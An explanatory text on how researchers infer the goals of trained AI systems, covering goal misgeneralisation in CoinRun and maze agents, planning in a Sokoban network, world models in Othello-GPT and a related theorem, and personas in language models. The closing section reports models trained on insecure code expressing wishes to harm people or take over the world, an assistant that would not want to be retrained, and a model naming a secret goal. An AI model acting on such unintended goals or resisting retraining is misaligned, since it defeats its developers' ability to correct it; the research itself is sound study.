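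Designers can improve on the predictor's confidence score by adding a physics-based score to it. *The physical foundation beneath protein generative modeling* (2026) highlights an analysis of 3,766 designed proteins that researchers had tested in the laboratory for binding to their targets. Adding a physics-based score helped identify the proteins that did bind. Without such a check, a design loop will tend to select sequences that the predictor overrates, and it will find more of them the longer it searches.

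## The CoinRun agent: one behaviour in training, two possible goals

Both of AlphaFold's possible goals fitted ordinary proteins, so we needed unusual ones to tell the goals apart. The same problem arises with systems that act. In a simple video game called CoinRun, researchers trained an agent that reliably collected a coin. When they moved the coin, the agent mostly ran to where the coin used to be. This is the best-known example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for an outcome its designers did not intend.

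### Moving the coin

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun to test how well agents cope with levels they haven't seen. The agent controls a character that starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a single coin at the right, which is the only source of reward. The level ends when the character gets the coin or dies, or after 1,000 steps.

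Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million steps. They used reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they have led to reward. The layout varied, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. In the test levels, the coin was in a random place that the character could reach. The agents still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

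In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a program that only moved or jumped to the right at random. The random program did nearly as well because the coin often lies on the way. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

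A random program is a poor comparison because it never learned to avoid monsters. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, made a better comparison by keeping the trained agent and making the coin invisible. The agent's average reward hardly changed, so it must have been hitting most of its coins by accident. But Langosco and colleagues found that their agents missed the coin less often than a policy that couldn't see it would have, so the coin may have weakly influenced where they went.

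When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels (about 2,000), the agents became much more likely to go for it in the test. Shah and colleagues trained agents with coins spread over only the rightmost fifth of each level, and those agents learned to find coins anywhere.

### What one changed level tells us

Suppose we are considering two goals for the agent, "get the coin" and "go right". Bayes' rule tells us how to revise the odds between them after each observation:

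new odds for "go right" = old odds × P(observation if "go right") / P(observation if "get the coin")

On an ordinary training level, we would expect the character to run to the right-hand end and touch the coin under either goal. If the probability of this is 95% under both, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, even after 100,000 levels. The training record is excellent evidence that the agent can play, but it doesn't help us choose between the goals.

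Suppose we move the coin, and that an agent pursuing the coin would get it 95% of the time, while an agent going right would get it 55.5% of the time, like the random program. The first agent would miss the coin 5% of the time and the second 44.5% of the time, so each miss multiplies the odds for "go right" by 8.9. If we started with even odds, a single miss would raise the probability of "go right" to 90%. Someone who started at nine to one in favour of the coin, because the designers rewarded getting it, would be at about even odds after one miss and at 90% for "go right" after two.

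A collected coin is weaker evidence. It multiplies the odds of "go right" by 0.58, which lowers an even chance to 37%. It would be stronger evidence if the experimenter had put the coin where a character heading right would never touch it. A missed coin is weaker evidence if the character died on the way, since that could happen under either goal. For this reason, Langosco and colleagues counted a run as goal misgeneralisation only if the character reached the end of the level without the coin.

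They also give reasons why the starting odds shouldn't favour the designers' goal too heavily. A substitute goal may be easier to learn because it depends on simpler features or because progress towards it is more frequent. For example, evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but people tend to care more about food and love.

The calculation compares only the goals we put into it. "Reach the wall" also fits the training levels and most of the test levels. To separate it from "go right", Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The character reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept going. The network that chose these moves had a second output, the critic, which estimated future reward and helped guide training. The critic's estimate was highest when the character was just left of the wall, and seeing a coin made no discernible difference. Someone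 who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

### Following the wrong guide

In the CoinRun experiment, researchers arranged the training levels so that the agent could learn the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues found another case in an agent that a different team had built for other purposes. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from game to game. It gained reward for each correct sphere, lost reward for each wrong one, and could observe its rewards. During training, an expert bot often visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it.

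In the test, Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with a bot that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed this bot too and did far worse than an agent moving at random. Its input included a signal that it was going wrong, but it never switched to looking for the right order. While the partner was an expert, "follow the partner" and "visit the spheres in the right order" had predicted the same behaviour.

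When Shah and colleagues flipped the agent's view upside down instead, it got stuck near the top of the map. This was a failure of skill, and it did less damage because an agent that does nothing coherent usually scores about zero. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that the two kinds of failure may need different remedies. If an agent plans towards the wrong goal, giving it a better model of the world could make it pursue that goal more effectively.

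### A goal or a bundle of habits

The CoinRun agent may just have a set of habits, such as pressing right, jumping at gaps and holding back from monsters, rather than the goal "go right". Each habit helped it earn reward in training, and together they would get the character to the end of a level even if nothing in the network represented the end. This reading assumes less about the agent. The network has no memory of earlier frames and no search procedure, and the random program got almost as many coins just by tending to go right.

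The best reply is that the habits would have to work together in thousands of unfamiliar layouts. As with AlphaGo's policy network, a list of habits long enough to predict the agent's moves would be much less convenient than saying "it is trying to get to the right-hand end".

Langosco and colleagues try to settle such cases with a definition: a policy misgeneralises its goal if its reward in the new environment is low and the method from *Agents and Devices* favours an agent over a device. They tested the method on artificial paths through a grid. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old location came from an agent, and 0.07 for a system that had memorised one route and otherwise moved at random. But the devices could react only to the type of cell in front of them, so the calculation ruled out only very simple habits. Langosco and colleagues concede that the calculation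 quickly becomes impractical in complex environments. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that they never formally define how low the reward must be.

Shah and colleagues avoid the dispute by using a definition that doesn't require the system to have an internal goal or desire. On their definition, a system has misgeneralised its goal if it could do the intended task in the new setting after a little tuning, but does some other task well instead. This is a reasonable way to classify failures, but we can apply the definition only once we have seen what the system does in the new setting, so it doesn't help us predict the failure.

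To tell the readings apart, we need a situation where the habits and the goal lead to different moves. In CoinRun, that could be a level where, as often happens in mazes, the only route to the right-hand end first leads back to the left. An agent that had the goal of reaching that end and could work out the route would turn back, while an agent with a habit of pressing right would push against whatever blocked its way.

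### A mouse with an editable pull towards cheese

Langosco and colleagues also trained networks to guide a mouse to a piece of cheese in a maze. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues examined a network trained only on mazes with the cheese somewhere in the top-right five-by-five squares. When the cheese could be anywhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

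Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner split at a fork. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A simple statistical model using three distances predicted whether the mouse would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy. One of the three was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which improved the prediction even after they allowed for the number of steps to the cheese. The straight-line distance would affect a mouse that turned aside whenever it saw cheese nearby, but not one that planned its route, since the mouse can't walk through walls.

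They then looked inside the network. About halfway through, it holds 128 grids of numbers, each a rough map of the maze, and 11 of these grids marked where the cheese was. They replaced the numbers in those 11 grids with numbers from another maze. The mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

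Changing just one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage of the network could send the mouse past the real cheese to a spot the researchers had chosen. This is the strongest evidence that the mouse had a goal, because it found its way through the maze to a place marked only by the edit. But the edit worked less well the further the spot was from the usual route to the top-right corner, and moving the real cheese worked better than any edit. If the mouse could pursue any marked location, its success should not have depended so much on how close the location was to the usual route.

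Mini and colleagues also recorded the network's activity with and without cheese in the maze and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting it made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Subtracting the vector often had the same effect as stopping the network from detecting the cheese at its location, so it may have removed something more like a belief than a desire for cheese.

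They conclude that the network has "multiple context-dependent goals". *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* uses a similarly broad notion of an internal goal, which includes any learned representation that functions as one. By this definition, the difference between several context-dependent goals and a bundle of habits is partly a matter of wording. The remaining difference is in how the mouse behaves in new situations. If it has goals, it should find another way to the cheese when someone blocks its route, and editing the marked location should redirect it throughout the maze. The edits only partly redirected it. A description between the two predicts this network best, namely that the mouse heads for the top right and turns aside for nearby cheese.

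### How much past behaviour can tell us

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how well an observer could predict what an agent will do in a new environment without looking inside it. They assume that the agent is guided by a world model, or at least behaves as if it were, and that it takes the decision its model predicts will do best on a measure of success the observer can also see. They also assume that the agent's beliefs about what each decision leads to are correct in the training environment. Even under these generous assumptions, the agent's behaviour in training is often not enough to determine what it will do elsewhere.

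Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. There are five equally common types of patient, two with good blood pressure and three with poor blood pressure. Treatment 1 works for both types with good blood pressure, and treatment 0 works for only one of them. Now suppose someone deploys the AI for patients who also take a drug that gives them all good blood pressure.

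The AI has never seen the last three types with good blood pressure, so it could believe anything about how they would respond. If it believes that only treatment 0 would work for them, it expects treatment 1 to help two types in five and treatment 0 to help four, so treatment 1 is behind by 0.4. If it believes that only treatment 1 would work for them, treatment 1 is ahead by 0.8. Both beliefs fit everything the AI did in training, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

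In this example, the observer can be sure that the AI will prefer treatment 1 only if

P₁(good and recovers) − P₀(good and recovers) + P(good) − 1 > 0

where "good" means good blood pressure, the subscript is the treatment, and all the probabilities come from training. Here the left side is 0.4 − 0.2 + 0.4 − 1 = −0.4. Suppose instead that 90% of patients had good blood pressure in training, and that 70% of all patients both had it and recovered with treatment 1, compared with 40% for treatment 0. The left side would be 0.2, and the observer could rule out treatment 0. So past behaviour is informative when the new situation was already common in training. As a situation becomes rarer in training, the left side falls towards −1, its lowest possible value. A coin in the middle of a CoinRun level is at that extreme.

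Bellot and colleagues also prove that if the AI's only information about a change is that it happened, the observer can't rule out any decision. Watching the AI in several environments narrows the possibilities.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) objects that these results take the agent's utility function as given, but an agent may have learned a goal that matched the training objective only in training, as seems to have happened in CoinRun. Bellot and colleagues do consider a medical AI that pursues its own notion of health. If this notion counts at least 90% of measured recoveries as healthy, the worst case falls from −0.4 to −0.64 for treatment 1 and from −0.8 to −0.82 for treatment 0. If we know nothing about how the AI's notion of health relates to measured recovery, both worst cases fall to −1. This answers the objection only when someone can justify an assumption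 about what the agent has learned to pursue, although the assumption needs to hold only in training.

### Preventing and detecting the failure

If past behaviour is such weak evidence of what an agent will do in rare situations, developers can try to make those situations more common in training. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun isn't always enough. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a mouse in mazes where the cheese was usually in the top-left corner. With ordinary training, the mouse kept going to the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in at least about 10% of the training levels. In another maze, where a dish usually marked the cheese, it was enough for the dish to be elsewhere in 1% of levels.

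Rare levels can have little effect because training rewards the average score. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels, a mouse that always heads for the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score may therefore produce a mouse that seeks either the cheese or the corner.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead chose training levels by regret, the gap between the agent's score on a level and the best possible score. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is elsewhere, so it gets more practice on those levels. They prove that an agent trained perfectly this way would not misgeneralise on any mix of the available levels. In practice, all their regret-based methods trained the mouse to go to the cheese when only 1% of levels had it elsewhere, but some failed when such levels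 were rarer. In a harder game with keys and chests, a method that had to estimate the best possible score from past attempts did worse than ordinary training. The approach also needs a correct reward on the rare levels and some way to generate them.

An earlier program by Armstrong and colleagues explored new CoinRun levels without any reward, formed two hypotheses about what the reward was for, and let a person choose between them. The agent then got the coin in 71.70% of levels, up from 59.13%. The researchers tested the method on only one game, and it belongs to the company that some of them work for, so the result needs independent confirmation.

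Other researchers try to predict the failure before the test. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines whether someone who knows how an agent was trained can predict its behaviour in new environments. It compares agents from over 100 training pipelines, testing each agent in more than 250 environments unlike those it was trained in.

*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) represents the policy as a readable tree of simple decisions. In its example, an agent learned to cross a room with the goal always in the top-right corner and lava always in the same place. Anyone reading the tree could see that the agent hadn't learned to look for the goal, and it got stuck when the researchers moved the goal or the lava. They call this goal misgeneralisation, but an agent that gets stuck isn't competently pursuing a different goal, and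 the behaviour looks more like a memorised route.

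## Sokoban and Othello networks: whether pursuing a goal requires a model of the world

The CoinRun agent could reach the end of a level by moving right and avoiding obstacles, so its success didn't show that it could work out where its moves would lead. Planning helps more in the puzzle game Sokoban, where the player walks around a small grid and pushes boxes onto target squares but can't pull them. A box pushed into a corner stays there, and the level may then be impossible to solve. Always pushing each box towards the nearest target would soon make many levels unsolvable.

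In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for planning in a Sokoban network that nobody had designed to plan. It learned only from reward, over 250 million moves, whereas Leela's chess network, which also looked ahead, had learned by imitating the results of a search. The Sokoban network is "model-free", meaning that its designers gave it no separate component for predicting the consequences of its actions. Networks of this type nevertheless play Sokoban better than MuZero, which plans with a learned model.

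### Finding and editing a plan

The levels were eight squares by eight, with four boxes and four targets. The network's memory has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the board, and the network updates it three times before each move. Bush and colleagues guessed that the memory might store a plan square by square. They trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which a box will next leave it. Either prediction could also be "never".

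The right answers aren't certain until the level is over, so a probe that gives them early must either read a prediction from the network or make one itself. Probes that used the network's 32 numbers for one square did far better than probes that used the board. The better probes had only 160 adjustable parameters, too few to do much planning themselves.

The probes' outputs, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected paths from boxes to targets. These paths grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and several often grow at once. In one level, the network marked a direct route for a box, then replaced it with a longer one because the direct route wouldn't work. In another, it switched a box to a different target.

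To test whether these paths guide the network's moves, Bush and colleagues edited them. They built 200 levels where the player could take a short or a long route to the boxes, and 200 where a box could take a short or a long route to its target. The network normally takes the short route. The researchers added the pattern for "never" to its memory of the squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long route. They counted an edit as successful only if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added random patterns of similar size.

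| Layer edited | Player takes long path, plan patterns | Player takes long path, random patterns | Box takes long route, plan patterns | Box takes long route, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random patterns often worked too, and their success rates varied widely, so the clearest result is for boxes in the third layer. The researchers had marked a direction only at the start of the longer route, and the network filled in the rest and solved the level. So the description "it is trying to get the boxes onto the targets" still predicted its behaviour after the edit, but "it takes the shortest route" did not.

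The network also plans better if it has more time. Bush and colleagues made it stand still for the first five steps, which gave it 15 extra updates to its memory. Across 1,000 levels, the probes' predictions became more accurate during these updates. The researchers then took copies of the network from the first 50 million moves of training and counted how many more of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels each copy solved with the extra time. The extra time reliably helped copies only once the probes could read their plans well. This correlation is weak evidence by itself, because many things about a network improve together during training, but it fits the results of the edits.

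Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found a plan that predicted their network's actions about 50 steps ahead. They also found that the network paces in circles at the start of a level, which gives it time to plan, and that training encourages this. Its plan gets longer and better during those first steps, but someone who saw only its moves might think it wasn't trying to solve the puzzle.

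### A model of pushing, but no written objective

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains part of how such a network builds its plans. Some of the grids of numbers in the network's memory stand for directions. A high number on a square in the "left" grid means that a box on that square will get pushed left. The connections between these grids encode how each action changes a position, so the network can extend a path one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative values, which count against a path through them. The paper describes the connections as part of a learned model of what actions lead to. Training by trial and error had therefore produced at least a partial world model.

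Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser requires both a search and an explicitly represented objective. The Sokoban network seems to search, since it develops several paths and replaces those that won't work. It is harder to judge whether it has an explicit objective, because these studies don't identify any part of the network that represents "all boxes on targets" and scores complete plans against it. The objective seems to be reflected in how the network plans, since it extends paths backwards from the targets.

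Ngo's account of goals suggests that "explicitly represented" is too strict a requirement. If an agent's goals can be formulated in whatever concepts it has, the network may need only concepts such as "target" and "this box goes left", with no separate formula for scoring plans. It would then avoid dead ends and find new routes as an optimiser would, which is the behaviour we wanted the goal description to predict.

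The best reply is that an explicit objective would be more useful to researchers. If they found one, they might be able to read it before the system encountered a new situation, or replace it and see the system pursue something else. The edits to the Sokoban network changed its route but not its goal. This usefulness is a good reason to look for explicit objectives, but it doesn't show that a system without one has no goal.

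The plans also appear in kinds of levels the network didn't train on. Bush and colleagues give examples with extra boxes and targets, and others where walls appear or disappear during play. They selected these examples and give no success rates, so we can't say how far the ability extends. The network's model, like a chess engine's, seems to cover only the board.

### A board without a player

Othello-GPT raises the opposite question, whether a system that has a world model must also have a goal. In Othello, two players place discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a line of one or more of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs. The player then turns the trapped discs over, which makes them the player's own. The legal moves therefore depend on who currently owns each disc, and a disc can change owner many times.

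*Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes training a small language model to predict the next move in a game of Othello from the moves so far. The model never saw a board or the rules, yet it almost always predicted legal moves. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) offers an analogy. Suppose you are playing Othello, and a bird outside the window starts calling out legal moves. It can hear the moves but can't see the board. You go outside and find two sorts of seeds laid out in a grid that matches your game. You would probably conclude that the bird was using the seeds to keep track of the board.

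The researchers could read the board from the network's internal activity, and changing this internal record of the board changed the moves the network predicted. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) adds that the network records whether each square is "mine", "yours" or empty from the point of view of whoever is about to move, rather than whether its disc is black or white. Once researchers knew this, they could control the network's predictions just by adding patterns to its activity. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board.

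Othello-GPT keeps track of the board as a player would, but we would predict its moves wrongly if we assumed it wanted to win. The model in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) learned from games in which every move was random but legal. Good players value the corners, because an opponent can't turn over a disc there. If ten moves are legal and one takes a corner, a player who wants to win will usually take it. A network that has learned the random games well should give the corner a probability of about 10%, the same as every other legal move.

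Another version of Othello-GPT learned from championship games. Those games contained more strong moves, so we would expect it to favour them, and "it wants to win" should predict its moves better. But "it predicts what a tournament player would do next" should predict the strong moves too, along with the mistakes tournament players tend to make. "It wants to win" might still be good enough for someone playing against it.

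### Good predictions from a bad map

Finding a representation of the board inside a network doesn't guarantee that the network's world model is sound. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) warns that probes can make an unsound model look sound, and cites an analysis that found Othello-GPT's model to be fragmented.

Good predictions don't guarantee a model of the world either. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows why with a version of Connect Four that continues until the grid is full. On a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows, a program that picks a column at random, without any information about where the discs are, will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

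They therefore propose two stricter tests. If two different histories lead to the same position, a model should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different positions, there should be some continuation that the model allows after one history but not the other, even if that continuation is many moves long. The random program fails the second test every time.

Vafa and colleagues applied these ideas to transformers that had learned turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The true map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. The transformers chose a valid turn nearly 100% of the time and usually found the shortest route. But the map the researchers reconstructed from the transformers' directions had streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist.

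On an ordinary journey, "it is trying to reach the destination" predicts such a network's behavior well. But when Vafa and colleagues introduced detours, which a driver with a decent map could handle, the networks' route-finding failed. The goal description was therefore a poor predictor when the networks needed an accurate map.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) takes a similar approach to physics. It trained a transformer on the orbits of planets, then tested how the transformer extrapolated from a little information about a new task. A network that had learned Newton's mechanics should extrapolate in line with the force of gravity. As *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) summarises the result, the transformer predicted orbits very accurately but didn't represent gravitational force, even after training on 20 billion tokens (the small units of data it reads).

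The same test on Othello models showed that they tended to extrapolate from the set of legal next moves. A model can do this even if a probe can read the whole board from it. Probes test whether the information is in the network, while the extrapolation test measures which information the network relies on when it learns something new. The extrapolation test is more useful for predicting behaviour in new situations. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* reports that models with better scores on this test also did better after further training on new tasks that depended on the same world.

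### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

The taxi networks had only one kind of task. A theorem from 2025 shows that, under certain conditions, an agent that could achieve a great many goals would need a better map. Cifuentes (2026) restates and extends this theorem in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in. If it takes action a in state s, it moves to state s′ with a fixed probability P(s′ given s, a). It can eventually get from any state to any other. The agent receives a goal from outside, and its deterministic policy maps that goal and the history so far to the next action. A world model here means a list of all the probabilities P(s′ given s, a), or a good approximation to it.

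The simplest goals require something to happen either now, at the next step, or eventually. Longer goals put these in order, such as "get to the kitchen eventually, and at the next step turn on the dishwasher". A goal can also include alternatives, any of which would satisfy it. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence it contains.

The theorem doesn't require the agent to be perfect. It requires that, for every goal up to depth n and every starting state,

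P(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best possible policy achieves it)

The number δ limits the agent's regret. If δ is 0.2, the agent succeeds at least 80% as often as the best possible policy.

The proof gives a procedure for extracting the probabilities. Suppose a robot pushes a door that sticks, and that a push opens it 35% of the time. We don't know this figure, but we can give the robot goals and see how it starts on them. We offer it two alternatives:

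1. Switch on a green lamp, then push the door 20 times, with the door opening at most k times.
2. Switch on a red lamp, then push the door 20 times, with the door opening more than k times.

The robot goes back to the door after each attempt. It can't change how often the door opens, so the only decision that matters is which lamp to switch on. The right choice depends on which result is more likely:

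| k | Opens at most k times | Opens more than k times | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 75% | Red |
| 6 | 42% | 58% | Red |
| 7 | 60% | 40% | Green |
| 8 | 76% | 24% | Green |

As we raise k from 0, a perfect robot chooses red until k reaches 7, then switches to green. We divide 7 by 20 and estimate the probability as 0.35. This matches the true probability exactly only by luck, since the robot would switch at the same point for any true probability between about 0.33 and 0.38.

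A robot with δ = 0.2 would also have to switch at 7. If it chose green at k = 6, it would succeed 42% of the time, only 71% as often as the best policy, which would succeed 58% of the time. With δ = 0.5, it could switch at 6, 7 or 8, so our estimate could be 0.30, 0.35 or 0.40.

In general, writing p for the true probability and p̂ for the estimate, the theorem guarantees that

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

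The estimate therefore improves as the agent can handle deeper goals or comes closer to the best policy. Each push involves two sub-goals (reaching the door to push it and getting the required result) and the lamp adds one, so twenty pushes make a goal of depth 41. With δ = 0.5, the formula guarantees an error of at most 0.15, although the largest possible error in our example was 0.05. Guaranteeing an error below 0.01 for a robot with this δ would take goals with a depth of about 9,100. A perfect robot would need only about 100 pushes, because it switches at the median number of openings, which is always within one opening of the average.

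The theorem does not cover an agent that handles only one-step goals. If the goal is to be through the door after one action, the robot needs to know only that pushing works at least as well as any other action. If so, pushing is the right choice whether it works 35% of the time or 90%. More generally, any set of one-step choices is optimal in an environment where all the actions have the same effects, and those effects can have any probabilities. The choices therefore don't limit the value of any single probability, though we can still infer from them which action the agent treats as better.

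The researchers who proved the theorem also tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents with different amounts of experience in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. With goals up to depth 50, the average error in the extracted probabilities fell from 0.157 for agents with 500 steps of experience to 0.034 for those with 10,000. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. But these agents planned with explicit models they had learned, so the test shows only that the procedure can recover a model from choices. It isn't evidence that agents without a built-in model acquire one.

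### What follows from the theorem

The theorem implies that if an agent does well at enough multi-step goals, its policy contains accurate information about what its actions lead to. The taxi networks are not a counterexample, because they had learned to reach single destinations, a much narrower set of goals. The theorem doesn't imply that the Sokoban network has a world model, because that network was trained for one kind of goal and might have managed with something less, so researchers had to look inside it to find out.

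A system can have a world model without having goals, as Othello-GPT shows. The theorem also doesn't help us discover an agent's goals, because somebody gives the agent each goal and the proof assumes that the agent pursues it. If we switched on the robot without giving it a goal, we could use the extracted probabilities to predict how often the door opens, but not whether the robot would go near it.

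One criticism is that the theorem builds in much of its conclusion. Giving the agent the goals in the proof is close to asking it for the probability we want to know, and few real tasks involve choosing between "at most seven times" and "more than seven times". The reply is that an agent capable of every goal up to some depth must be capable of these too. Cifuentes also shows that the procedure can use simpler goals, each with only two sequences to choose between. In our example, the agent could choose between having the door open three times running and having it stay shut five times running. This set of goals is much smaller, but they are still mostly bets about how often something happens.

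A second criticism is that the theorem shows that the information is in the agent's policy but leaves open whether the agent uses it as a model. The procedure would extract accurate probabilities even from a table like the noughts-and-crosses player's, if the table listed the right action for every goal and every history. In practice, such a table would be impossibly large, since even the number of Cifuentes's simpler goals grows exponentially with depth. A real agent would therefore need a more compact way to produce its choices. It might do so by consulting a model, but the theorem does not show this.

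The extensions to other kinds of agents also show how little the theorem can require. Cifuentes proves that it applies to agents that choose partly at random, provided that δ is below 0.5, though their choices give less precise estimates. The sticking door example takes its numbers, a probability of 0.35 and 20 attempts, from his illustration of this result. In that illustration, an agent with δ = 0.2 can have three different switching points, whereas an agent that never chose at random would have only one.

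Cifuentes then extends the result to agents that can't see everything, and even to an agent that can't tell any two states apart, which he calls "somewhat counterintuitive". These goals don't reward speed, so after its first choice the agent can move at random until it has made enough attempts. It needs to know the relevant probability and do some arithmetic, but it doesn't need to know where it is, and it can achieve the goal without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes notes that the result might be false if the agent also had to be quick. If the goals referred to what the agent observes instead of the actual states, it might not need to know the underlying world at all.

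### What counts as a world model

Part of the disagreement is about what "world model" means. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) points out that the term has no precise definition and that researchers have used it for different things. The survey *World Models* (2026) defines a world model as an internal model that predicts how an environment changes and how those changes depend on an agent's actions. The model can leave out details of the world as long as it supports useful prediction and control. The theorem's list of probabilities fits this definition, and so does at least part of what Taufeeque and colleagues found in the Sokoban network.

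Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, focus on how a network represents the current state of the world and leave the effects of actions to later work. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose network turns camera images into a position on a floor plan, then uses that position to decide how to move. They also require that the representation isn't a trivial consequence of the network's data or task. Without that condition, a network given the floor plan as input might count as having learned a world model just by passing it on.

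Vafa and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a network recovers the true world model only if it allows exactly the sequences that are possible in that world. They found that Othello networks could do well on the usual tests and still fall far short of this standard. Othello-GPT can therefore have a world model in the sense that it keeps track of the board but lack an accurate one by their definition, and the experimental findings don't conflict.

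When we predict a system's behaviour, the definition matters less than which part of the world the model covers and whether the system uses that model. If a vacuum cleaner represents its position on a floor plan, we can expect it to behave differently in the kitchen and the hall. To predict whether it will go round through the kitchen when someone shuts the hall door, we also need to know whether it can work out where its moves would take it and whether it is trying to get to the other side of the door.

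## A language model finding its way through a grid: whose goal, and how strongly pursued

Suppose someone types a small map into a chatbot, with an A marking the chatbot's position and a G marking its destination, and asks for one move at a time. The chatbot answers "up", "left" and "left", and arrives at G. With the vacuum cleaner, we at least knew which machine we were asking about, but here three different things could have the goal of reaching G.

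The goal could belong to any of three things. The first is the network, which takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token. The second is the character that the network writes as, such as the helpful assistant that its developers call Claude. The third is the whole system once somebody has given it a task, which may last only until the conversation ends. Which of these has the goal affects what we should predict. If the network has it, the goal could influence anything the network writes, including a short story. If the character has it, the goal should appear wherever the network writes in that character's voice, whatever the task. A goal that comes with the task should disappear when the next user asks for a poem.

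### Predicting the next word

Predicting the next word is only part of a language model's design objective, and a design objective is different from a goal, so people are mistaken when they say that a model only wants to predict the next word. In the first phase of training, developers show the network a vast amount of existing text and adjust it to give a higher probability to whatever token came next. In a later phase, post-training, people or other AI systems rate its replies, and the developers make highly rated replies more likely.

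A system with the goal of predicting the next word correctly should steer conversations towards text that is easy to predict. Asked for a route to G, it might suggest reciting the alphabet instead. The first phase of training never rewarded this kind of steering because the text to be predicted already existed, as with AlphaFold and its archive.

Others use the same design objective to argue that a language model can't have goals or know anything about the world. The philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, reply that representing the world can be a means of predicting text. A network with some grasp of physics will be better at predicting a physics textbook, much as Othello-GPT used an internal representation of the board to predict moves. They add that human thought also depends heavily on recognising patterns, yet nobody concludes from this that people understand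 nothing. So we have to look at what the network does to judge whether it has goals or knowledge.

### Goals in the character

The case for the character comes from *The Persona Selection Model*, by Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They point out that a network can't predict stories or arguments well without keeping track of what the people in them want. In one of their examples, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants the same job. A version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from before post-training continued the story with David writing a lukewarm reference. We can explain this by David's ambition, and nobody would say that the network wanted the job.

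On this account, post-training selects one character, the Assistant, and fills in its traits. If we know the Assistant prefers not to help with harmful requests, we can also predict that it won't want its developers to retrain it to help with them.

Some of the evidence comes from training models on bad behaviour. Models trained to put security flaws into code also began to express wishes to harm people or take over the world. Writing insecure code doesn't require such wishes, but a person who secretly sabotages code is more likely than most to be malicious. When the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, the models didn't become broadly malicious, just as a child who plays a bully on stage doesn't learn to bully. The character account leads us to expect this difference, while saying that the model has a habit of writing insecure code does not. But here the account explains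 results that researchers already had, which is easier than predicting new ones.

It also gives us a reason to distrust what a model writes about its goals. Marks and colleagues wrote the beginning of a passage of private reasoning for Claude Opus 4 and stopped just before the words that would name a secret goal. The model filled in "making paperclips". They find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged this goal. Paperclips are a stock example in writing about dangerous AI, so the network probably supplied the sort of secret goal an AI in that writing would have.

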